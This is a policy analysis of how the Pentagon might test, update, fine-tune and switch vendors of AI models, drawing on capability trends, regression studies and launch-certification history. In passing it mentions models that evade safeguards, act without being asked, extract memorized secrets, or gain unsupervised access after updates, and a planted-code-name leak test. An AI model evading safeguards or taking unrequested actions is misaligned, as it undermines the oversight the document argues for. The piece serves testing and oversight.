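METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has the best-known estimate of how fast they improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If a review lasts *t* months, the approved model will trail the newest one by a factor of

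2^(*t* / 3.6)

The table also shows the result for a slower trend, a doubling every seven months, which was the average from 2019 to early 2025.

| Length of review | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times behind | 1.1 times behind |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | about 100 | 11 |

The department took roughly eight months to add Grok to GenAI.mil. A customer who waits for a rocket gives up much less than one who waits for an AI model. For example, the upgraded Falcon 9 of 2015 could lift about 30 percent more than the previous version.

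The factor of 100 doesn't mean that a two-year-old model is a hundredth as useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed at a given rate, with length measured by how long human experts take. The headline figure uses a success rate of 50%, which is low for military work because somebody would have to check every result. For many jobs, an older model is also good enough. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to summarize a field report, a model with a horizon of several hours can probably do it, and a horizon of several days adds little.

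METR's tasks are mostly about software, where a computer can check the answer. Developers train models heavily on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and works less well when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and might not extend to other work. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment, and models did poorly on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Intelligence analysis often depends on this kind of judgment, since the right answer may emerge months later or never, so models are probably improving at it more slowly than the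 headline trend suggests.

Statisticians have questioned the measure itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for older models than for current ones, whose horizons are well beyond half an hour.

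The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 10 percent error in the doubling time, the two-year gap could be anywhere from 67 to 170 times, but the 30-day gap would still be about 1.2 times.

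Benchmark scores may overstate how well models perform on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

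The trend could also change. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and they could no longer multiply the computing they devoted to it. Ten times a year equals a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by November. Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration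 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A two-year review would be far too slow under any of these assumptions. The choice between one month and six is much closer. If models improve at military analysis only as fast as the seven-month trend, a six-month review leaves the department behind by a factor of 1.8. For the most sensitive uses, the extra months of testing could easily be worth that gap.

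### What an update can break

A new version is usually better on average, but the average can hide losses on particular tasks that users depend on. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured gains and losses on individual questions across two successive upgrades of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 questions, 50 times each: 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the model's success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times as a check, the method found almost no changes.

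| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

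The first upgrade raised the average score on all three tests, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse than its predecessor on 25 of the 500 knowledge questions and 25 of the 300 instruction prompts.

The drop in instruction-following after the second upgrade came almost entirely from formatting errors. When the scoring program ignored small differences in layout, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. GPT-5.6 Sol could still do the tasks, but 9 percent of its answers broke the required format, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5.5. Someone reading the answers might not notice, but a program that relies on the layout could fail.

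An update can also change how much computing power a model needs. On the instruction prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol used 36 percent more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than GPT-5.5. The longest exchanges grew by about two-thirds. Many commercial customers would pay a larger bill, but a classified cloud with a fixed number of computers would serve fewer people.

Xu and Wu's percentages probably overstate the damage to everyday work, because they deliberately picked tests that the models sometimes fail. They also studied only one company. The knowledge test had only four questions on military science, so the changes in the success rate on those questions, which fell from 54.5 to 27 percent and then recovered to 43, reveal little.

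*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments (2026)* covers judging whether a document is relevant to a search, a task closer to sorting intelligence reports. Across six families of models, some of the worst losses came after major overhauls, while smaller revisions of the same model did less harm. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since losses were far larger with one of two standard prompts than with the other in nearly every family.

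Experience with real software is similar. *When the Model Retires (2026)* examines open-source programs whose developers had to replace a model because its vendor was withdrawing it. Among the changes that the researchers checked by hand, the results depended on the vendor and on whether the developers had moved before the shutdown:

| Vendor of the retired model | Something broke, moved before shutdown | Something broke, moved after shutdown |
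|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42% | 63% |
| Google | 33% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 4% | 19% |

The ranking followed how much notice the vendors gave. Most of these failures were obvious, such as an error message in place of a feature. But in 14 of 180 cases the program kept running and gave bad results. A dog-identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time, and another program's AI analysis failed for weeks before its developers noticed. Developers are more likely to write a note about a change that went wrong, so these rates may be too high. Even so, a military user should worry most about the silent failures.

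There is less evidence about agents, which carry out a series of steps. Xu and Wu cite a test by the data company Toloka that ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows, five times each, and also found tasks on which the newer model did worse. Small losses add up over many steps. A model that completes each of 20 steps correctly 99 percent of the time finishes the whole task 82 percent of the time. If an update lowers the rate for each step to 98 percent, the model finishes the task only 67 percent of the time.

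Officials could run fewer tests after an update if they could predict which tasks it would harm. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates (2026)* tested several ways of predicting this on six model updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and computer code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same answer worked better. No method worked everywhere, so officials still have to run the full set of tests.

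### How an update reaches a classified network

A vendor normally can't update its model on a classified network the way a phone maker can send an update to every customer overnight, Anthropic's unrebutted evidence in its lawsuits indicated. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, stated in a March filing that "Anthropic does not have the access required to disable the technology", according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In April, Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon could test each model before using it, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

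The developer delivers each new version to the hosting cloud, and it goes through the same kind of security tests and evaluations as each new version of Claude did. A senior official then has to authorize its use, and an integrator such as Palantir connects it to the software that people use. If any of these steps is slow, users keep the old version.

The 30-day target depends heavily on the official's part in this process. The strategy calls for "rapid" reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's authorization instead of repeating the review, but it does not specify whether a new version may run under the old version's authorization. If every version needs a new authorization, the target will be very hard to meet, but if none does, officials will have accepted the risk of models that did not exist when they signed.

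Automation could shorten the security review. On October 23 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper, which speeds up security approval for vendors that want to sell it software, and it plans to add frontier models to the testing soon (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). This could save weeks, but a faster security review won't show whether a new model has become worse at reading field reports.

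Unlike most commercial customers, the department can keep using a version until its replacement is ready, and even run both for a while, if the deployed copy can't change or disappear without the department's consent. But OpenAI runs its models behind safety filters that it operates and updates. A changed filter can block a request that the model answered the day before, even if the weights stay the same, so the department would have to test the filter and the model together, and again whenever either changes.

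### What the department has in place of certification

No office in the Pentagon certifies AI models the way Space Systems Command certifies rockets. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to Congress, but those trials suit a missile whose design is fixed before testing starts. The January strategy did give the AI office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "objectivity", a response to models that Hegseth considered ideologically tuned. The office must also measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and continued funding will largely depend on those figures. Usage is a poor substitute for testing because people may like a fast, confident model even if it is often wrong.

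Congress had asked for something closer to certification three weeks earlier. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains several provisions on testing AI. The most important is section 1533, which creates a team to assess the models the department uses, under the department's chief AI officer, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, an entry in a database of AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the first two deadlines below, and AGORA gives the last two:

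| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| June 2027 | Finish a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use |
| 2028 | Assess the major AI systems |
| 2030 | The team ends |

*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for parts of the act, adds that the framework must cover models already in use as well as future purchases. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these requirements because they are law. But the framework isn't due until 18 months after the act passed, and few legal requirements will constrain the board before then. At METR's rate, the models will have gone through five doublings by that time, a factor of 32.

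Two other provisions are narrower. Section 1512 required a security policy for AI systems within 180 days, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, but that policy covers attacks on the systems, not the quality of their answers. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a requirement that intelligence agencies track how well their AI performs and develop testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These rules also cover public models that an agency hosts in classified environments, but they apply only to the intelligence community, so they don't bind most of the military.

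Civilian agencies test models too. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute at NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after their release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has mostly looked for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, so a model can pass its tests and still be bad at a commander's work. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc".

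In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, how they protect those weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and dangerous flaws or worrying behavior within a week.

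This would give the department much better warning of trouble than it has now. But unlike launch certification, the "certification" in the bill is a company vouching for its own paperwork. The $100 million threshold could also exclude some of the largest vendors if it counted only money committed. The four prototype agreements of 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, but OpenAI received a commitment of only about $2 million at signing.

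The House may push in the other direction. Its Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act included a section called "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Testing each version against the last

Software engineers have an established way of approving frequent changes, called regression testing. They run the same full set of tests on each new version to find anything that used to work and no longer does. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends regression testing for programs built on language models after every model update, even a minor one.

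The department could use the same method to sort updates into minor ones that could go into service quickly and major ones that would need a fuller evaluation. The Air Force's rule for rockets was based on physical changes, such as engine thrust, which engineers could identify before a flight. Nobody can tell from a model's new weights which tasks it will do worse, so the sorting has to rely on test results. The vendor's version number is not enough, since the three models Xu and Wu studied were all numbered as small steps, yet each upgrade reliably worsened the answers to some questions.

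One possible set of rules would be:

| Test result | Class | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No critical task gets worse, the output format holds and few ordinary tasks get worse | Minor | The new version replaces the old one within 30 days |
| One kind of work gets worse, such as translation | Major for that work | Translators keep the old version until someone fixes their prompts |
| A critical task gets worse | Major | A full evaluation comes first |
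| The model gets much better at long, many-step tasks | Major for agents | Evaluators test what it can now do before it gets access to other systems |

The second rule matters because a single verdict for the whole department would make almost every update major. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the answers to between 4.4 and 15 percent of the questions got reliably worse with each upgrade, depending on the test. Judging each kind of work separately would let most users have the new version immediately, but the cloud would have to run two versions for a time, which takes more of its scarce classified computers.

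Each test also has to run many times, since a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. Suppose the old version gets a question right with probability *p*₁ and the new one with probability *p*₂. If evaluators ask each version once, the chance that they see a right answer turn into a wrong one is

*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)

If the old and new versions of a model both get a question right 80 percent of the time, the chance that the old version answers correctly and the new one answers incorrectly on a single attempt each is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. On 1,000 such questions, an update that changed nothing would produce about 160 false alarms. If the success rate on a question really falls from 90 to 60 percent, comparing single attempts reveals the drop only 36 percent of the time. Xu and Wu's data show the same problem: a comparison of single attempts caught 87 of 202 real regressions,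 and half of its 175 alarms did not match a reliable regression.

Repeating the tests takes little time. Xu and Wu collected 135,000 answers from three models in 15 days, about five days per model, and the department could reuse the old version's results. Writing the questions and establishing the correct answers would take longer, and experienced analysts would have to do both before an update arrives.

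The department would need to choose its questions differently from Xu and Wu, who left out tests that the models nearly always pass because such tests are of little use for measuring improvement. The department would want many of these tests, because people stop checking tasks that a model has always done correctly. It would also have to score the format of each answer separately from its content, and include a few past cases where a mistake would have been especially serious.

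The department would have to write its own tests, because public benchmarks would be unsuitable. When Xu and Wu sampled 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, only two still got a mixture of right and wrong answers from any of the three models. Vendors can also train on public questions. The department would need to keep its tests secret from the vendors and replace some of them regularly. The assessment team that Congress ordered could run the tests, and would be a better choice than a vendor that wants the sale or an integrator that has already connected the new model.

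Regression tests check only for things the old version could do, a serious gap that the last rule in the table addresses. A new version that passes every test may also be able to work unsupervised for many more hours, get into systems the old one couldn't, or take steps nobody requested. An update that improves a model this much could be riskier than one that makes it slightly worse at summaries.

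## Models tuned on classified data

A model update creates extra work for anyone who fine-tuned the old version, because the tuning does not carry over. How much extra work the Pentagon faces depends on which of its models vendors have trained further. By September 2026 Vincent was describing the department's new models as "military-tuned", but there is good evidence of extra training for only one military model, Anthropic's Claude Gov.

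### Which military models have had extra training

A company can make a model behave differently for military users without changing its weights. It can write standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation, connect the model to military documents, or loosen the filters that screen requests and answers. Users would struggle to tell these changes from further training, because a model that refuses fewer requests may have new weights, new instructions or a looser filter.

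Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude Gov as a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) adds that the models refuse less, understand intelligence documents better and are stronger in important languages and dialects. Instructions alone could reduce refusals, but they would do little for a dialect the model barely knows. AIChief reports that Anthropic staff with security clearances built the models. That doesn't show they trained Claude on classified data, because a developer can tune a model for classified work using unclassified examples and customers' feedback.

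The evidence for the other vendors is thinner:

| Model | What is public | Trained further? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Anthropic calls it custom and fine-tuned | Yes, though apparently not on classified data |
| OpenAI's custom national security models | OpenAI offered them in 2025 on "a limited basis", according to The American Bazaar (2025) | Unclear |
| OpenAI's "Mission Models" | A contract document, which OpenAI calls a rejected draft, provides for their "refinement" | Unclear |
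| ChatGPT Mil | An everyday assistant on GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* | No public evidence |
| Grok for Government | A productivity tool on the same portal | No public evidence |

The Intercept found that the 2025 prototype contracts with all four companies use similar language and refer to future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. "Refinement" could mean further training or just better instructions. OpenAI has ruled out supplying models without safety training, but it could still train a model further on military tasks.

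### The plan to train on secrets

In March 2026 a defense official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that training would take place in an accredited data center, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models did with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

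Tuning models on classified data would be a change, because models on classified networks had been using secret documents to answer questions without being trained on them. Earlier training contracts had covered older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

Other reports, including Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, all relied on MIT Technology Review's story, so the only source for the plan is one unnamed official. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the training had begun. This is weak evidence either way, because the department publishes little about its classified AI agreements. In July the Office of Senator Warren complained that the department had released "virtually no details" of the contracts.

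### Why tuning stays with one vendor's model

Suppose a unit wants a model to sort field reports by type. Its analysts label thousands of old reports, and a training program shows them to the model one batch at a time. For each report the program calculates a loss, which measures how badly the model did:

*L* = −log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 1.6 if that probability was 20 percent and about 0.1 if it was 90 percent. The program then works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many thousands of steps the model labels reports more accurately, although nobody can identify which weights hold what it learned.

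Engineers often leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the tuned model uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. An adapter 16 columns wide needs only 131,072, less than 1 percent as many, to adjust all of them.

An adapter is easy to copy, but it is a set of adjustments to one model's weights and is no use with another model. Another company's model may have weight tables of a different size. Even if the sizes match, weights in the same position do different jobs, because the two companies trained their models separately.

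The same problem arises when a vendor replaces its own model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. Some developers' minor versions may be similar enough for an old adapter to work partly, but the unit would have to test each one.

Tuning makes it harder to keep up with new versions. If a vendor releases a model every four months and a unit needs two months to tune and test each one, the unit will be a version behind half the time. Tuning may not always be necessary, since a new untuned model can do a task better than the old tuned one. Trying the untuned model first takes little effort and could save the two months.

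### Secrets in the weights

Models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, especially those that appeared many times. A user could try thousands of prompts to extract a code name or the identity of a source. A filter can block known code names, but it will probably miss a paraphrase.

The less dramatic problem is access control. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments, and people see only what they need for their work. If every analyst's assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window", says Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company (Fortune, 2026). Raymond sells to government customers and so has an interest in the subject, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A database can check a reader's clearance before it opens a document, but a tuned model can't separate what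 it learned from one document from what it learned from another.

The cautious response is to classify the tuned model as highly as all its training data combined, but fewer people can then use it. The alternative is to tune a separate model for each compartment. With six compartments and three new versions a year, engineers would have to tune and test 18 models annually.

Removing a secret is also difficult. If an agency decides that a report should not have been in the training data, the safe remedy is to retrain from the untuned model without it. Differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit how much any one record affects the weights, reduces the risk of exposure in advance. It usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and it protects a name that appears in one report far better than one that appears in two hundred.

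### Retrieval, which leaves the documents outside

Retrieval lets a model use classified documents without training on them, so their contents aren't stored in its weights. Software splits the documents into passages and stores a list of numbers that roughly represents the meaning of each one. When an analyst asks a question, the software excludes passages the analyst isn't cleared to see, finds the remaining ones closest in meaning to the question, and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer.

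This solves several of the problems above. An agency can delete a document at any time, and the model will stop using it. If the agency changes vendors, the documents and their access rules stay where they are. The agency may have to recalculate the strings of numbers if they came from the old vendor's model, but that doesn't require an analyst's help.

Retrieval also has weaknesses. The search can miss the passage that matters. The model can repeat a secret in a summary that somebody then sends to the wrong person, although a human analyst can do that too. If an integrator owns the search software, the agency may depend on the integrator instead of a developer.

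The main limitation of retrieval is that it supplies facts but does little to teach skills. It works well for the question "Which units moved last week?" because the answer is in a document. Recognizing a camouflaged launcher in a radar image takes training on thousands of examples, which tuning provides. For text, a useful compromise is to have the software find the ten labeled reports most like a new one and show them to the model as examples. This probably gives some of the benefit of tuning, and it works with any vendor's model.

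A sensible policy would be to start with retrieval and tune models only where tests show a large gain on an important task. Nobody has published figures on how much tuning on classified data would add, so the Pentagon's proposed trial with unclassified images would be worth running even if it led to nothing else.

### What a unit can take to another vendor

The most valuable parts of a tuned model exist before the training starts. A unit can take the following to another vendor:

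- The reports and their labels, which take the most human time to produce.
- Test questions with known answers, if the unit has kept them out of the training data.
- The written instructions, though they may need rewriting for the new model.
- Records of the model's past answers and the analysts' corrections.

The last item needs care because, where analysts simply accepted the old model's answer, the record reflects that model's judgment more than their own, and a new model trained on it will learn the old one's mistakes.

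A unit can also train a smaller model on the tuned model's answers, a technique called distillation. The smaller model could be an open-weight one that the department runs itself. It would be worse than the original at anything outside its narrow task, and it would inherit the original's errors. Commercial terms often forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. It is arguable whether a report-sorting tool competes with ChatGPT, so the department would do better to get permission in the original contract. It would also have to distill the tuned model before losing access to it.

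### Who keeps the tuned weights

Under the Pentagon's standard purchasing rules, its rights in software depend mainly on who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it normally gets unlimited rights, which let it modify the software and pass it to another company. If the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights. If both paid, the government can usually share the software with other contractors for government work. Even unlimited rights are a license, and the company generally keeps ownership. For commercial software, the government mostly accepts the license that other customers get.

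The rules were written for drawings and ordinary programs and fit tuned models badly. The vendor paid to develop the base model, and the government may have paid for the tuning. An adapter keeps the tuning in a separate file from the base model, but if the training changed the original weights directly, nobody can separate the government's share from the vendor's.

These rules do not automatically apply to the prototype agreements either, because other transaction authority lets the parties negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's agreement now runs until June 2027, a year longer than first planned, according to HigherGov, so the parties still have time to settle what happens to any tuned models when it ends. The terms public so far don't include who would keep the weights. In the March plan, the official mentioned only ownership of the data.

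The possible arrangements differ a great deal in what they would leave the department:

| The department's rights | If the vendor leaves |
|---|---|
| Its own data only | It has to tune another model from the beginning |
| Ownership of the adapter | It keeps a file that is useless without the vendor's base model |
| A license to go on running the tuned model | The model keeps working but gets no updates, and the department needs computers to run it |
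| A license to run, modify and share all the weights | It can continue without the vendor, almost as it could with an open-weight model |

A leading developer would be reluctant to offer the last of these, because its weights are its most valuable trade secret. If the tuned weights are classified, the vendor can't take them back to its own offices, whatever the contract says about ownership. As a result, neither side may be able to use the model without the other.

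A license would not have helped in the Claude dispute, because the department itself ordered Anthropic's products off its networks, and the order would have covered a version of Claude tuned at public expense. Rights to the weights protect the government if a vendor stops supplying it or goes bankrupt, while reusable data also help if the government drops the vendor.

### An example: moving 50,000 reports from vendor A to vendor B

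The unit and all the numbers in this example are invented.

An intelligence unit has 50,000 field reports that analysts have labeled by type, with a separate mark for urgent ones. At three minutes a report, the labeling took 2,500 hours, or about 15 months of one person's work. The unit set aside 5,000 reports for testing and tuned vendor A's model on the other 45,000. The tuned model gets 94 percent of the test reports right. Then the department tells the unit to stop using vendor A.

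| Item | What happens in the move |
|---|---|
| Reports, labels and labeling guide | The unit keeps them |
| The 5,000 test reports | The unit keeps them |
| Analysts' later corrections | The unit keeps them if it can export them from the integrator's software |
| Prompts | The unit keeps the text but has to adapt it to B |
| The tuned version of A | The unit loses it |
| Training | The unit repeats it on B's model |
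| Security approval | The unit needs a new one, unless the approval for B already covers tuned versions |
| Accuracy, output format, refusals and leaks of secrets | The unit tests them all again |

The training is a small job by developers' standards and might take days. The approval could take much longer, since adding a vendor to GenAI.mil took seven to eight months. If the department has already approved B and can train it on the same network, the whole move might take six weeks.

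In the meantime the unit can use B without tuning. Suppose untuned B labels 88 percent of reports correctly and 200 reports arrive each day. It would then make about 24 errors a day instead of 12, or roughly 500 extra errors over the six weeks. Those errors are tolerable if analysts read every report anyway, but dangerous if they rely on the labels to decide what to read.

After tuning, B also scores 94 percent. The unit still needs to do more testing, because the two models won't make all the same mistakes. Each gets 300 of the 5,000 test reports wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the average for models from different families in the experiments on shared errors, the formula from those experiments gives about 91 reports that both get wrong. The other 209 of B's mistakes are on reports that A got right, so analysts who have learned where A is unreliable will have to learn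 where B is. The overlap could be larger in practice, since the unit trained both models on the same labels, including any wrong ones.

If 1 percent of reports are urgent, the test set contains only 50 urgent ones. If B finds 45 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent, which is too wide a range for a commander to rely on. Testing on 400 urgent reports would narrow the range to about three points either way, but the unit has only about 500 and needs some of them for training. The unit should start collecting more while A is still working.

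To check for leaks, the unit can put a few dozen invented code names into the training reports and then try to make the tuned model output them. If it outputs several, it would probably output real ones too. The unit also has to repeat the test for B, because the result for A doesn't show how much B memorizes.

The unit could also prepare for a switch, as engineers did with the GPS III satellites. It could tune both A and B from the start, which would double the training and testing but not the 2,500 hours of labeling. Running the 5,000 test reports through an untuned B every few months would take less work. The unit would then know that switching from A would lower accuracy by six points until it had tuned B, and if a later version of B closed the gap, the unit could stop tuning altogether.

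## Which parts of the launch arrangement carry over to AI

A unit that keeps a second vendor's model tested and ready does on a small scale what the Air Force did for launches. The Air Force needed more than a certificate to make a second supplier usable. Seven parts of its arrangement helped, and most have at least a partial counterpart in military AI.

| Part | What it did for launches | Military AI today | What could fill the gap |
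|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Told companies what they had to prove | Security requirements only | Published tasks and pass marks, with secret questions |
| Government insight into the design | Let engineers find weaknesses before a flight | Tests of answers, with little view of the training | Inspection of the vendor's methods, and more testing |
| Credit for a track record | Let flights replace some scrutiny | None | A record of updates that broke nothing important |
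| Planned shares | Kept a second company in business | None announced | A share of the daily work for each vendor |
| Standard interface | Let GPS satellites change rockets | Depends on the integrator | Connections and answer formats that the department owns |
| On-ramps | Let newcomers join an existing contract | No regular dates | Regular dates, and trial runs on old work |
| Payment for standby capacity | Kept crews and launch pads ready | None announced | Reserved classified computers |

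### Judging a vendor

The Air Force's certification guide set criteria for lift, reliability, the connection to the satellite and manufacturing, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. A launch company could read them before spending anything on certification. AI vendors can read the Pentagon's security requirements, but the department has not published how well a model must do military work. After the prototype awards of 2025, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four vendors' models, and did not get a full answer.

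Criteria for AI are harder to write than criteria for launch, because an orbit can be specified in numbers, while two good analysts can disagree about which of two summaries is better. The department could start with tasks that have right answers, publish those tasks with a pass mark for each, and keep the test questions secret. The Air Force did much the same in its 2019 launch competition, when it published the nine orbits but not the number of launches it expected to each.

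Government insight carries over least well. An engineer with SpaceX's drawings could work out what would happen if a valve stuck, but nobody can work out how a model will behave from its weights. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in Anthropic's case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Officials can still inspect the vendor's work, including the data it trained on, the requests it taught the model to refuse and how it decides a version is ready. The bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would make vendors report some of this. For the rest, the department has to rely on testing.

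Competition can also leave the government knowing less about its vendors. When the Air Force moved from reimbursing ULA's costs to fixed-price competition, GAO warned that the service would have "significantly less insight" into cost and performance, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Urges Air Force to Adjust EELV Procurement* reported. AI vendors mostly sell the Pentagon versions of commercial products, so the department starts with little insight and has to bargain for more, which it can do best while several vendors want the work.

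A track record is much easier to build for a model than for a rocket. A commentator in NASA Watch's *GAO Report on EELV New Entrants Guide* thought NASA's cargo program gave SpaceX a big advantage in certification, presumably because it supplied flights and data that rivals lacked. A model can answer thousands of test questions in a day, far more trials than a rocket gets. If it gets about 3,000 right in a row, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time on questions of that kind, because 0.999 to the 3,000th power is about 0.05.

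A model's record applies only until its next update. The department could also keep a record for the vendor that carries over from one update to the next, counting how many consecutive updates the vendor had released without making the model worse at a critical task. At four updates a year, a vendor would need three and a half years to match the 14 consecutive successful launches that the longest certification route requires. A good record could therefore shorten the testing of a new version but not replace it.

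### Keeping a second vendor usable

The Space Force reserves launches for ULA partly so that ULA will still be in business when the Space Force needs a second rocket. Since 2008 the Defense Department and NASA have committed more than $48 billion to SpaceX and ULA, according to GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025). OpenAI and Google would survive without the four AI prototype agreements, which had a combined ceiling of $800 million. A vendor's presence on classified networks is more fragile, because it depends on cleared staff, approved hosting and working software connections that the vendor has little reason to maintain if nobody uses its model. Any share of work reserved for an AI vendor should therefore include daily use of its model, even if the share is small.

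Connecting a language model is easier than fitting a satellite to a rocket, because every language model takes in and returns text. The difficulties come from the systems around the model. Emeny, Jaeger and colleagues (2026), who include the chief technology officer of a Navy warfare center, trace vendor lock-in partly to proprietary architectures and data formats. The department could write and own a specification for how its programs send requests and how answers must be laid out. A short program could then reject any answer in the wrong layout, whichever vendor's model produced it.

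Existing launch on-ramps set a date for joining, but in 2011 the U.S. Air Force went further by looking for near-term missions that newcomers could fly. It planned to use those flights to collect the data it needed for certification. A new AI model could similarly work through old unclassified reports during its security review, without any risk to a live operation. By the end of the review, the department would know how good the model was as well as how safe it was to connect.

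Standby capacity needs more thought. A vendor can copy a finished model cheaply, but somebody has to supply the classified computers that run it. Suppose *n* vendors divide the work equally, and the department wants to carry on if any one of them drops out. The others have to absorb the lost share, so the department needs

*n* / (*n* − 1)

times as many computers as it would need without any reserve. That is twice as many with two vendors, 1.5 times with three and 1.33 times with four. A third launch provider adds much less protection than a second, but a third AI vendor makes the same protection cheaper.

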